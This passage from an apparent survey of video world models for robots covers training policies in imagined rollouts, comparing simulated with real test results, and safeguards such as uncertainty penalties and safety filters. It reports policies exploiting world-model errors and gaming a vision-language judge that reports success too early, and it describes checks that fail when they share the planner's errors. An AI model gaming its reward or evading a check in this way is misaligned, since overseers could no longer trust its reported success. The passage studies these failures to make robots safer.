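| Three tasks, Piper arm (Jiang and colleagues) | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| Placing a cup (Liu and colleagues) | 13.3% | 36.7%, then 50.0% |
| Pushing a cube (Liu and colleagues) | 26.7% | 40.0%, then 53.3% |
| Packaging a phone (Zhou and colleagues) | 30% | 75% |

Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 16.7 percentage points across all six of their real tasks. Jiang and Liu's groups ran 30 attempts per task, so individual results are imprecise. For example, the cube policy's second improvement, from 12 successes to 16, could easily be chance.

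Before-and-after figures also don't show how much of the gain came from imagination, because these methods collect extra recordings on the real robot too. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *VLAW*, using a robot arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles. In each of two training rounds, they recorded 50 real attempts per type of task and generated 500 imagined ones. Success rose by 39.2 points over the two rounds. A second policy that learned only from the successful real attempts gained 11.6 points less, so most of the improvement came from real practice.

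Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison in a standard simulator, giving every method the same 2,500 recorded attempts for each group of tasks. The starting policy, trained on one demonstration per task, succeeded 40.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning directly on the recorded attempts raised this to 44.6%. WMPO, a 2025 method that trains a video model on the attempts and then trains the policy inside it, reached 50.9%, though it gained nothing on the group of long tasks. Jiang and colleagues' own method reached 69.5%. Training in a video model can therefore produce much larger gains from the same real experience, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the model and training method.

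### Why the simulator has to change with the policy

As a policy improves, it acts differently, reaches new situations and makes new mistakes, which the world model's training recordings cover less and less well. A fixed world model can therefore be accurate when policy training starts and inaccurate a week later.

Guo and colleagues measured how much the training recordings affect a world model's accuracy. They replayed 50 real interactions in their model, of which 30 had succeeded and 20 had failed. After training on expert demonstrations, the model showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After further training on the policy's own attempts, it showed only one failure as a success, but the number of successes it correctly showed fell slightly, from 28 to 26.

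These rates have a large effect on what a policy learns. Suppose that a policy really succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. The expert-trained model would show about 19 of those as successes, together with 44 of the 80 failures, so 70% of the successes the policy learned from would be false. With the retrained model, the figure would be about 19%. The problem is worst for weak policies because they fail more often, and each failure may be shown as a success. The sample is small, though, and the retrained model's lower error rate holds only for actions like those in the recordings.

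*World-VLA-Loop* repeats the correction in a cycle. Liu and colleagues begin with about 50 successful attempts per task and 50 near misses, such as a gripper that closes just beside the cup. The model correctly predicted the outcome on the real robot 90% of the time when its training included the near misses, up from 54% without them. They train the model on these recordings and let the policy practise in it. Then they run the improved policy on the real robot, add its successes and failures to the recordings, and train the model and the policy again.

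The cube task shows why the cycle is needed. The imitation policy tended to push the cube crookedly. During the first round in the video model, the policy began moving in front of the cube because the model mispredicted the result of that movement. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. The real attempts exposed the error, the retrained model predicted the movement better, and the next policy pushed more precisely. Each new policy started again from the imitation policy, so it did not carry over the movement learned from the model's error.

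Real success on the cube task still rose from 26.7% to 40.0% during that first round. A policy can exploit errors in the world model while improving at the real task, so a higher success rate doesn't rule out such exploitation.

Ha and Schmidhuber proposed this kind of cycle in 2018 for tasks harder than their own. Jiang and colleagues update the model only once, using 1,500 of their 2,500 recorded attempts to train the first model and the other 1,000 to correct it. In every version, the robot has to carry out the exploit before anyone can record that it fails. That is acceptable when the robot is handling a cube and a dustpan, but not when it is working near people.

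Researchers can also keep the policy from relying on the model's weakest predictions. Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts from recorded images taken shortly before the decisive moment, especially in failed attempts, so the model has less time to drift before the gripper reaches the object. Zhou and colleagues do the same for each stage of packaging the phone. Liu and colleagues leave out the simulator's longest tasks because the generated video becomes too blurred to train on after about 300 frames.

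Randomness needs more care here than in Doom, where it was added to the model's predictions and made exploits unreliable. Here it is in the policy's actions, which have to vary for the policy to discover better ones. If the policy varies every small movement separately, the arm jitters in a way that no recording in the data shows, and the model's predictions get worse. Zhou and colleagues therefore vary a whole stretch of movement together.

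(Another approach is to lower the score of rollouts where the model seems uncertain.)

### When the judge is wrong

Even a perfect prediction can't be used to train an agent until it is scored. Ha and Schmidhuber's model predicted the agent's death directly, but if a robot's task is to put a cup on a plate, a person or program has to judge whether the predicted video shows the cup there. Researchers often use a vision-language model to classify the video as a success or failure.

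In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and fit it in place, and a vision-language model acted as the judge and supplied the only reward. Over five training runs, the reward rose but the arm never completed the task. The policy learned to produce whatever the judge accepted, and in tasks like this the judge tended to report success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the object.

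This experiment used an ordinary simulator, so the images of what happened were correct and all the errors came from the judge. With a video model, prediction errors add to the judge's errors, and the policy gets the same reward for either.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by improving the judge's instructions. A second vision-language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions and tested each version on a few demonstrations, cut off at different points. The score gave avoiding false successes a hundred times as much weight as recognising true ones. An instruction that made the judge always answer "no" therefore scored almost perfectly, and the rewriting rarely recovered once it had found one. To deal with this, the researchers ran the process several times and kept the best result.

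Liu and colleagues instead built the judge into the video model, as a small extra network that reads the predicted codes. On the real robot task they tested, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 84% for a general vision-language model given the same generated frames. On one simulated task, the figures were 90% and 58%. Training the judge and the video model together also made the video more accurate. But both kinds of judge work from the video model's prediction, so if the model predicts a successful grasp, an accurate judge will report success even if the real grasp would fail.

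The term "reward hacking" also refers to a different problem, which can arise when researchers use reinforcement learning to improve the video model itself. The model generates a video, an automated scorer rates it, and training makes highly rated videos more likely. No robot acts in this process. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* that videos could score high even when blur or shadows hid faulty physics, almost nothing moved, the background had become simpler, or objects broke physical laws while seeming to follow the instruction. One video with the important part hidden scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

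In the experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues, the policy learns the wrong behaviour even though the world model stays correct. In Li and colleagues' case, the world model itself gets worse, which could then cause every policy trained in it to learn the wrong behaviour.

Li and colleagues' alternative scorer first describes what is visible in the video without access to the task, then compares that description with a fixed list of requirements. This makes it less likely to report an event just because the instruction mentioned it. It gives no credit when the essential part of the video is hidden.

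### Telling exploitation from ordinary error

A difference between imagined and real results is not enough to show that a policy exploits its model. The world in which monsters never shoot would flatter any policy. What marks exploitation is that the gap

J_model(π) − J_real(π)

grows as training goes on, where J is the average total reward as before. Suppose that a policy succeeds in 30% of imagined attempts and 20% of real ones before training. If it reaches 90% and 80%, the model is too optimistic, but no more so than at the start. If it reaches 90% and 35%, much of the apparent progress is false, although the robot has still improved. If real success falls to 15%, training has done harm.

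The gap may also grow because the policy has moved away from the recordings, to where the model is less accurate in general. As a control, researchers could change the original policy by a similar amount without regard to its score, then measure the gap for that policy too. If the gap grows just as much, the cause is distance from the recordings, but if it grows mainly for the trained policy, the search has been selecting for model errors that raise the policy's score. None of the experiments above includes this control.

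Few of these experiments track the gap between the judge's reward and true success. Gumbsch and colleagues come closest, plotting both throughout training. Bojarski and colleagues noticed the two measures diverging over successive versions of PilotNet. Ha and Schmidhuber report both, but only for finished policies.

The robot studies mostly report real-world success only before and after training. Liu and colleagues plot success on their two real tasks during training, but they measured it inside the world model and give physical results only for the policies at the end of each round. In *PiL-World* (2026), a new video model reduced the error in estimated success rates from 63.2% to 12.0%. The model was used there to test policies, and an error of that size could become much larger once a policy trains against the same model.

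Part of the reason is the work involved in testing on a real robot. Testing five stages of training on two tasks, with 30 attempts at each task per stage, takes 300 attempts, and someone has to reset the scene every time. But Jiang's, Liu's and Zhou's groups also ran experiments in ordinary simulators, where measuring the true result of every stage takes only computing time.

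## Comparisons of imagined tests with real outcomes

Testing a policy on a real robot is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. In a video model, nobody has to reset the scene, and a test can include a knife or a person's hand without risk. But the test is useful only if the real robot would behave the same way, so several groups have run the same policies both on real robots and in video models and compared the results.

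### Google DeepMind's test of eight policies

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a robot with two arms and four cameras. The model takes the current images and a sequence of planned arm positions, and generates the images all four cameras would record next. The policy uses these images to choose its next movement, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

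The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. The study included more than 1,600 real trials, counting the tests of unfamiliar scenes described below. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the real ones.

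The team used two statistics to measure agreement between imagined and real success rates. The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the points on a graph of one rate against the other come to a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and about 0 if the two rates are unrelated. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures ranking errors. For each policy, testers take the largest difference between its real success rate and that of any policy the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. The MMRV is the average of these differences, so swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates adds little to it.

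Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real attempts, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator ranks the second and third policies in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 0.10, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07. The correlation is 0.84. Both figures look respectable, although every prediction is at least 15 points too low. So even when a simulator ranks policies well, a developer may not be able to use its predictions to judge whether the best policy is good enough to use.

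### Edited scenes and unsafe behaviour

To test unfamiliar scenes, the Gemini Robotics team used an image generator to edit the overhead camera's picture from a written description. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo then generated the other three camera views. The team also rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as it could with real items and ran the robot in them.

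For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the soft toys would harm performance least, the cloths more and the new objects most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only four kinds of change, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate at least this strongly about 7% of the time.

The simulator was less able to distinguish between five policies when they had to handle new objects, because all of them did badly. The videos still showed how a policy could fail. In one example, one policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana instead.

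The team also used the simulator for *red-teaming*, deliberately looking for ways to make a system misbehave. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, filtered the proposed scenes, keeping those with a hazard that could be recognised only from the picture and the instruction together. In one scene, the simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way to the block. In another, it closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the team set up both scenes with real props, the real robot did the same things.

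Both runs could still count as successes. But the team reports examples, not a rate, so it is unclear how many imagined hazards would not occur on the real robot, or how many real hazards the simulator would not show. Contact with small objects remained difficult to simulate, and in one video a new object appeared spontaneously while the gripper was handling another.

### The right order and the wrong numbers

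*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, shows that a useful simulator can be much smaller. For each task, the researchers recorded about 600 episodes of a robot playing with the objects, which took one person around six hours. The resulting model can run for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one graphics card.

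Wang and colleagues compared four types of policy at various stages of training. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements in the simulator and in reality. Correlations between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, and on three of the four tasks the policies scored slightly higher in the simulator. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the simulator for choosing promising policies and do not treat its scores as real success rates. The 20 arrangements came from the same range as the simulator's training data, which probably made the simulated and real scores agree more closely.

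Other studies report even higher correlations. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between 4,188 imagined runs of eight policies and a public leaderboard of real-world results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 matched real sessions. In that study, however, the video model received the recorded actions from each session. The policies did not respond to imagined images, so a false image could not lead them into a further mistake.

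A correlation can also be high because the policies differ widely in ability. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies whose success rates in a conventional simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. A video model used for comparison reached a correlation of 0.91 but ranked the best policy last among the top three. Those three succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of attempts in the simulator, while the video model estimated about 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%. This kind of mistake matters most among strong policies, because developers are usually choosing between those when they decide which version to release. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight policies correctly, and its estimates were within seven percentage points of the simulator's rates.

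Many models make the opposite error and overrate weak policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports this for two models that it also compared with a conventional simulator. The models overrated the weaker policies most, which shrank the differences between policies. In comparisons with physical robots, Ma and colleagues found that entries in a public competition often overestimated success. In an example of the same bias from *MiraBench* (2026), the written instruction described a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift.

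Failure data can reduce this optimism. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, the share of failing actions for which the model predicted something closer to success fell from 90% to 33%. But a less optimistic model is not always better at separating successes from failures. On one group of simulated tasks, their model gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to 99% of successes.

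A video model's settings can change how it ranks robot policies. One common way to save time is to remove noise in fewer passes. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes models that, with only two passes, ranked the policy Octo above another, OpenVLA, although OpenVLA is better on real robots.

Simple measures of a simulator's video can be misleading about how well it tests policies. In Ma and colleagues' study, models with steadier backgrounds tended to be worse at testing policies (a correlation of −0.45), because a model that generates a still picture whatever the action has a perfectly steady background. Measures of visual quality did much better, with a correlation of 0.78, but some of that agreement arose because the human scores they were compared with were based on how realistic the video was as well as whether the outcome was right.

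All these comparisons cover only the policies the researchers tested. The review *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a fault in the model. This happened with the driving network PilotNet. A developer who keeps selecting policies by their imagined scores therefore needs to keep checking those scores against real outcomes.

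### Steering a model towards an accident

Even a good model may not show an accident in an ordinary test. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above a table, the beans may or may not spill, and the model's starting noise determines which outcome it generates. If 2% of possible rollouts include a spill, there is only an 18% chance that ten random rollouts will include one.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for noise that produces the bad outcome. A tester describes the outcome in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A vision-language model watches the generated video and estimates the probability that the answer to "did this happen?" is yes. The score is

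log P(yes) − log P(no).

The method works out how to change the noise to raise this score, generates a new video, and repeats the process 10 or 20 times. It also penalises noise that stops looking random, because such noise can produce videos of things that could not happen. In a test with a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed, removing the penalty led the model to generate videos of failures for many action sequences that were actually safe.

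On six tasks with a robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 100 real failures. Steering raised the share of failures that the model showed from 54% to 94%. It did not make coffee spill from a closed bag or sticky sweets spill from an open one, which suggests that the method does more than add accidents to any scene. But a set made up only of failures cannot show how often it would wrongly reject a safe action. (When they used the steered rollouts to decide which demonstrations a policy should learn from, its success rate rose from 39% to 71%.)

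The tester still has to think of the accident and describe it. Each rollout takes several minutes with current models, and the score can rise without any meaningful change in the video. "Plausible" also means plausible according to the model, which may be wrong about what can happen.

Seo and colleagues demonstrated this last limit with the driving model Vista. They trained one version on recordings that included collisions and left another unchanged. Steering could not make the unchanged version show a collision, and its steered videos matched the descriptions of collisions less well than random videos from the version trained on collisions.

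### When the training data contain only good driving

The shortage of accidents in driving recordings causes Vista's difficulty and also affects predictions about reckless steering. When a planner tests the action of steering off the road, a model trained on those recordings may show the car staying safely in its lane instead of leaving the road.

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap without crashing real cars. They used CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, to generate 88,000 clips of about five seconds each. One simulated driver was competent, while another chose its steering and speed at random, which produced the kind of driving that people rarely record. These clips made up only about 2% of the combined dataset, which also included about four million clips from online driving videos and 85,000 from NAVSIM, a set of real drives with recorded actions.

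During training, the model sometimes predicted NAVSIM drives without the car's path as input, since a good driver's next move is often obvious from the picture. It always received the path for CARLA clips, because a sudden random turn can't be predicted from the picture.

Yang and colleagues then measured how closely the car in the generated video followed a commanded path, using 540 examples from real drives that the model had not seen. They also tested whether the model could choose between two driving policies in 300 difficult scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. For this they added a network, trained on CARLA data, that scored videos and penalized faults such as collisions.

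| Model | Path error (lower is better) | Driving score after choosing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 | 59.2 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 1.18 | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 74.1 |
| Best possible | 0.58 | 94.2 |

The CARLA clips helped on both measures, but more of the improvement over Vista came from other changes, including a different base model and training method. Either policy alone scored about 47, and averaging their planned paths scored 66.8, so choosing between them with Vista was worse than averaging them without a world model. ReSim beat averaging but was still 20 points short of a perfect choice.

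The path test in the table used competent driving. For reckless actions, Yang and colleagues asked people which model's videos looked more realistic and followed the commanded path better, and ReSim received the most votes. These votes are weaker evidence than a comparison with real accidents, because a convincing video may still show the wrong stopping distance. Crashes in CARLA also follow its physics engine, so a model trained on them could learn the engine's errors.

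### One accident in 10,000 runs

The correlations above provide little evidence about rare accidents. Suppose a robot injures someone once in every 10,000 runs, and researchers compare the simulator with 300 real trials. The chance that those trials include no injury is 0.9999^300, or about 97%. The comparison would almost certainly look the same even if the simulator had the injury rate completely wrong.

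Suppose a second policy is ten times as dangerous, causing one injury in 1,000 runs. There is still a 74% chance that 300 trials of it will cause no injuries. If both policies complete 80% of their tasks, they will appear at almost the same point on the graph, and the correlation will not reflect the difference in danger.

With no injuries in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is about 1%, which is 100 times the true rate in the example. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 real runs without an injury. At the rate Ma and colleagues cite, those runs would require 1,200 hours of human work. The testing would have to start again if the policy changed substantially.

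Imagined runs are much easier to repeat than real ones. If the model is right, a million of them should include about 100 injuries. If it shows only half of the injuries that would really happen, they will include about 50, and a tester who knows about this fault can correct for it. But if the model always leaves out the worker behind the curtain, they will include no injuries, and neither will another million runs.

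Finding a hazard in simulation is therefore much more useful than finding none. The Gemini Robotics team could check the hand and the scissors with a few props, and a false alarm would have wasted only the time needed to set up the scene. When testers find no hazard, the policy may be safe, but they may also have never created the dangerous situation, the model may have predicted it wrongly, or the judge may have overlooked it.

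How much a clean result proves depends on how often the test detects a hazard when there is one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a policy has a particular fault, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the fault 54% of the time, as in the robot-arm failures before steering, a clean result lowers the probability of the fault to about 32%. With a detection rate of 94%, it falls to about 6%. But those rates came from known failures that the testers could describe, and they may be much lower for an accident nobody has thought of. If the model can't generate the accident, the probability stays at 50% no matter how many runs are clean.

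## Trials of safeguards, and of attacks on them

Passing a test in a video model is weak evidence that an agent will avoid accidents the model can't generate, so developers also need safeguards while the agent is running. Some safeguards keep the agent away from plans whose results its model may have predicted wrongly. Others score danger separately, override the policy, train the model more on accidents, or generate an image of each movement's result before the robot makes it. Nearly all depend on a learned predictor, which may make the same mistakes as the plan it is supposed to check.

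### Short rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

The simplest precaution is to imagine only a short way ahead. In 2019 Michael Janner and three colleagues presented *model-based policy optimization* (MBPO), which trains a policy on short rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has actually visited and may last only one step, so errors have little time to build up. On a simulated four-legged walker, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as a leading model-free method did after three million. Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to video by starting rollouts just before the gripper reaches an object. The safe horizon is a mathematical argument for keeping rollouts short.

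Short rollouts don't help if the first step is already wrong. In 2020 Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues presented MOPO, a method for agents that learn only from recordings. It lowers the reward wherever the model seems unsure:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty.

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. To estimate uncertainty, MOPO trains several networks on the same recordings from different random starting points, and uses the largest spread that any of them predicts for the next state. Many later methods instead use the disagreement between the networks, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty. Yu and colleagues proved that if the uncertainty estimate is always at least as large as the model's true error, suitably scaled, a policy's penalised total reward never exceeds its real total reward. This condition is not guaranteed to hold for real networks.

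A penalty can change the plan of the robot in the aisle. Suppose that ten networks score plans C and F, and the planner averages their scores. Plan C goes through the curtain. For its second move, nine networks predict an empty aisle and a reward of −0.4, while one predicts a collision with the worker and a reward of −10.4. The average is −1.4, and the standard deviation, which measures disagreement here, is 3.0. Plan F stops short of the curtain, and all ten networks agree about it. With λ at 0.5, the scores are as follows:

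| Plan | First move | Second move | Total | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1.0 | −1.4 | −2.4 | 1.5 | −3.9 |
| F | −1.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 | 0 | −3.3 |

The robot would choose C without the penalty, but any λ above 0.3 makes it choose F and stay clear of the curtain. If the worker had disappeared from all ten networks' predictions, however, the predictions would agree, the penalty would be zero, and no value of λ would protect her. A very large λ would also make the robot avoid every unfamiliar place, including the harmless ones.

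Ten networks also take ten times the computation. PlaNet's 10,000 rollouts per decision would become 100,000, far too many for a large video generator. Training several small predictors that share one encoder takes less computation, but if the encoder leaves out information about the worker, none of the predictors can recover it.

### A separate limit on danger

If a collision only lowers the reward, a large enough gain can outweigh it. In the aisle, a collision subtracts 10 points, so a delivery worth 12 would make up for one. SafeDreamer (Weidong Huang, Jiaming Ji and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training a Dreamer-style model to predict a separate safety cost. In one version, the planner limits the total predicted cost and chooses the plan with the highest reward within that limit. If too few plans meet the limit, it ranks plans by cost instead. Another version raises the weight on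 cost while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it again afterwards.

In a standard set of simulated safety tasks, SafeDreamer kept safety violations close to zero, even when the agent had only camera images as input. The agent had to learn what was unsafe by encountering it, which is acceptable in a simulator. SafeDreamer's limit on violations, like a penalty for them, can't protect a person whom the world model leaves out of its predictions.

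### Filters that override the policy

A *safety filter* replaces a policy's proposed action with a safer one only when the proposed action is dangerous. The filter relies on a *safety value*, V, which is the smallest distance from failure that the agent will reach if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, the agent cannot prevent the failure.

Suppose that the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 0.5 metres to stop. When the worker appears 0.3 metres ahead, the robot hasn't touched her yet, but V is already −0.2 metres. The filter must therefore act earlier, using the rule

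use the policy's action if V(predicted next state) > threshold; otherwise use the backup action.

Engineers have long calculated such values from equations of motion, a method called *reachability analysis*, but a failure such as spilling a drink is harder to put into equations. In 2025 Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy instead calculated the safety value in a world model's compressed state, using a classifier trained to recognise failures in that state.

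Such a filter may confidently rate an unfamiliar situation as safe. Later that year, Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy addressed this by treating high uncertainty as a kind of failure, so their filter steers the robot away from situations where its predictors would disagree, as well as from known hazards. They set the permitted disagreement by *conformal prediction*, which roughly means measuring the disagreement on familiar cases that the model did not train on and choosing a level that only a small share of them, perhaps 5%, exceed. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter detected danger early and proposed safe, familiar actions. The 5% limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't limit how many real hazards the filter misses.

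### Staged failures for a driving planner

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the simulator CARLA to add the bad driving that ordinary recordings lack, as Yang and colleagues did. Its recordings cover 22 million steps, or about 613 hours. Less than half came from an expert policy driving normally. Most of the rest came from 13 half-trained policies with random disturbances added to their actions, and a smaller share came from the expert with scripted mistakes, such as staying on the accelerator when it should brake. The script delayed braking only if the expert could still stop in time afterwards. The recordings include more than 30,000 collisions, and every step is labelled with what the expert would have done.

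SAFER's world model works from a bird's-eye map supplied by the simulator, not from camera video, so it never has to recognise a pedestrian in a picture. At each decision, the planner imagines 270 action sequences, each 1.6 seconds long, and scores them by

score = predicted return − 50 × average collision probability.

A small network called the risk head estimates the probability that a collision has happened by each step. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so the risk head could learn from the recordings that braking causes crashes. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues penalised it in training whenever extra braking raised the predicted risk. (The rule isn't always right. In a second simulator, where other traffic doesn't react and slowing down can cause a rear-end collision, they switched it off while the planner learned from its own driving.)

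They tested successive versions on 76 routes, three times each. The driving score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 0.65 | 27.9 | 19.5 | 14.9% |
| Planning without a risk penalty | 0.62 | 31.7 | 20.6 | 7.0% |
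| Planning with the penalty | 0.70 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 4.8% |
| After learning from its own driving | 0.77 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 6.6% |
| After retraining with more pedestrian data | 0.80 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 11.0% |

Planning without the penalty was no better than imitation, and the car ran more red lights. Adding the penalty reduced pedestrian collisions by 38%. Training the planner on its own driving helped in the towns where it had practised, but not in the two towns that supplied no training data. The last version hit fewer people but got stuck more often, and it still had a collision about every 4.5 kilometres in the benchmark's dense traffic.

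Every version in the table was trained on the staged failures, so the table can't show how much they contributed. DreamerV3, trained on the same recordings but without SAFER's planner or risk head, scored 0.82, not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80. It also hit fewer pedestrians than SAFER, at 1.1 per 100 kilometres. The recordings may therefore matter more than the planning method. SAFER's own training took 107 hours on at most two graphics cards, and each decision takes 22 milliseconds.

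### Picturing a movement before making it

A *world-action model* is a single network that generates both a robot's next movements and a video of their result. Robots that use one usually carry out whatever movements it generates. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a check before each batch of 16 commands, or about one second of movement.

The network first proposes a batch of commands. It then holds them fixed and generates a small, rough picture of what each of the robot's three cameras would show at the end of the batch. A much smaller network, Safe-Guard, takes these pictures as input, along with the current camera views, the joint positions and all the commands. It estimates the risk of each command and of the whole batch. If any estimate reaches a threshold, the robot backs away towards where the last accepted batch began, and the first network proposes another batch. After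 three rejections in a row, the robot stops.

To train Safe-Guard, Shan and colleagues altered expert demonstrations, ran them (mostly in simulators) and labelled about 25,000 cases by outcome. A case counted as hazardous if, for example, the robot arm hit something or an object fell. On 1,352 new cases, Safe-Guard detected 567 of the 613 hazards and raised false alarms in 60 of the 739 safe cases. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe cases accepted) was 92.1% over three training runs, but only 75.9% on four tasks not in its training data.

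The check lengthens each decision from 92 to 124 milliseconds. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel about 3 centimetres in the extra 32 milliseconds.

In 400 simulated trials, the share with a hazardous event fell from 27.0% to 10.8%, and the robot completed its tasks at least as often. Retreating more often does not alone explain the benefit, because in a smaller test, rejecting batches at random at the same rate reduced the share only from 27.5% to 25.0%.

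Shan and colleagues also compared an earlier version of Safe-Guard with a conventional collision check that was given the exact shape and position of every object. Both rejected about 7% of batches in the same 400 trials.

| Check | Trials with a collision first | Trials with a fall or slip first | All hazardous trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 56 | 108 |
| Geometry | 11 | 49 | 60 |
| Safe-Guard | 14 | 25 | 39 |
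| Both | 9 | 27 | 36 |

Geometry was slightly better at preventing collisions but did little to prevent dropped objects, because the shape of a grasp doesn't show whether it will hold. Imagined pictures helped most with falls and slips for the same reason.

In another 160 trials, Safe-Guard rejected 208 batches, 161 of which would have been harmless. A high share of false alarms is normal for a check that looks for rare events. Each rejection added only about 1.4 seconds, but a car that braked needlessly at that rate would endanger the traffic behind it.

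On a real robot arm with staged hazards, Safe-Guard reduced dangerous runs from 43 in 60 to six. Without imagined pictures, it reduced them to 13. Success on five ordinary tasks was 74.0% with Safe-Guard and 75.5% without it. There is much less evidence about injuries, since only 126 of the 7,392 hazardous training cases involved a knife near a person's hand or a sharp object near a model animal.

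The researchers also tested whether Safe-Guard needs the robot's own video network. Its balanced accuracy on one set of cases was 84.9% without imagined pictures, 87.6% with pictures from a separately trained world model, and 89.7% with pictures from the robot's own network. Reusing the robot's network avoids training a separate world model and, in this comparison, was more accurate. But the separate model began as a copy of the same video network and learned from the same demonstrations, so the comparison can't show whether an independent model would catch mistakes that the robot's own network misses.

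### When the plan and the check are wrong together

If a world model loses track of a worker behind a curtain, a safety check that uses the same model will approve a plan that runs into her. Wang and colleagues trace such *common-mode failures* to shared data and shared internal representations in their survey of world-model safety. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, describe the result as a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified.

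A check can stop far fewer harmful plans when it makes the same errors as the planner. Suppose a planner proposes a harmful plan once in 100 decisions, and a check misses 8% of harmful plans. If their errors are unrelated, about eight harmful plans get through in 10,000 decisions. If the check shares every error that misled the planner, all 100 get through.

SAFER provides the clearest evidence of this problem. Qu and colleagues first tested its risk head on recordings from its own training data. Given the actions that had led to 450 collisions, the risk head estimated a collision probability above 0.5 in at least 95% of cases from one second before impact. It never did so in 4,500 decisions from safe driving. The finished system then had 67 collisions with vehicles or pedestrians during its test drives. The risk head's estimate exceeded 0.5 at any point in the last 1.6 seconds in only about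 three of them.

The risk head still had some value, but the planner had already used it to reject the plans that looked dangerous. The remaining collisions were therefore mostly ones the risk head had failed to predict. In general, a warning works poorly as a second check on plans that were already optimised against it.

WAtcher's results are less clear on this point. One version of Safe-Guard detected 84% of hazards in altered expert demonstrations but 74% of those in the robot's own proposals. A similar check with a separate world model also did worse on the robot's proposals, detecting 66% of hazards compared with 73% in the demonstrations. Shared weights are therefore not the only likely cause of the drop, and the robot's own mistakes may be harder to detect than staged ones.

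A general-purpose model trained on different data might be more independent. Shan and colleagues gave GPT-6-Astra the imagined pictures, the rules and some examples, and tested it on 57 hazards from unfamiliar tasks. It detected 43, compared with 36 for Safe-Guard, but raised three times as many false alarms. It still depended on pictures from the robot's own network. The general models in this test also typically took 21 to 48 seconds per answer, which is too slow for checking one second of movement.

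### How well warnings match real errors

A warning is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that about one in ten plans with a stated risk of 10% goes wrong. In 2025 Zhiting Mei and colleagues at Princeton trained video models to estimate their own error in each small region of the picture. The estimates were well calibrated on scenes like those in the robot recordings used for training, and helped to detect unfamiliar scenes. An earlier study by the same group separated uncertainty due to a vague prompt from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge. Inter-seed variance, one of the MMBench2 warning signals, can miss this distinction.

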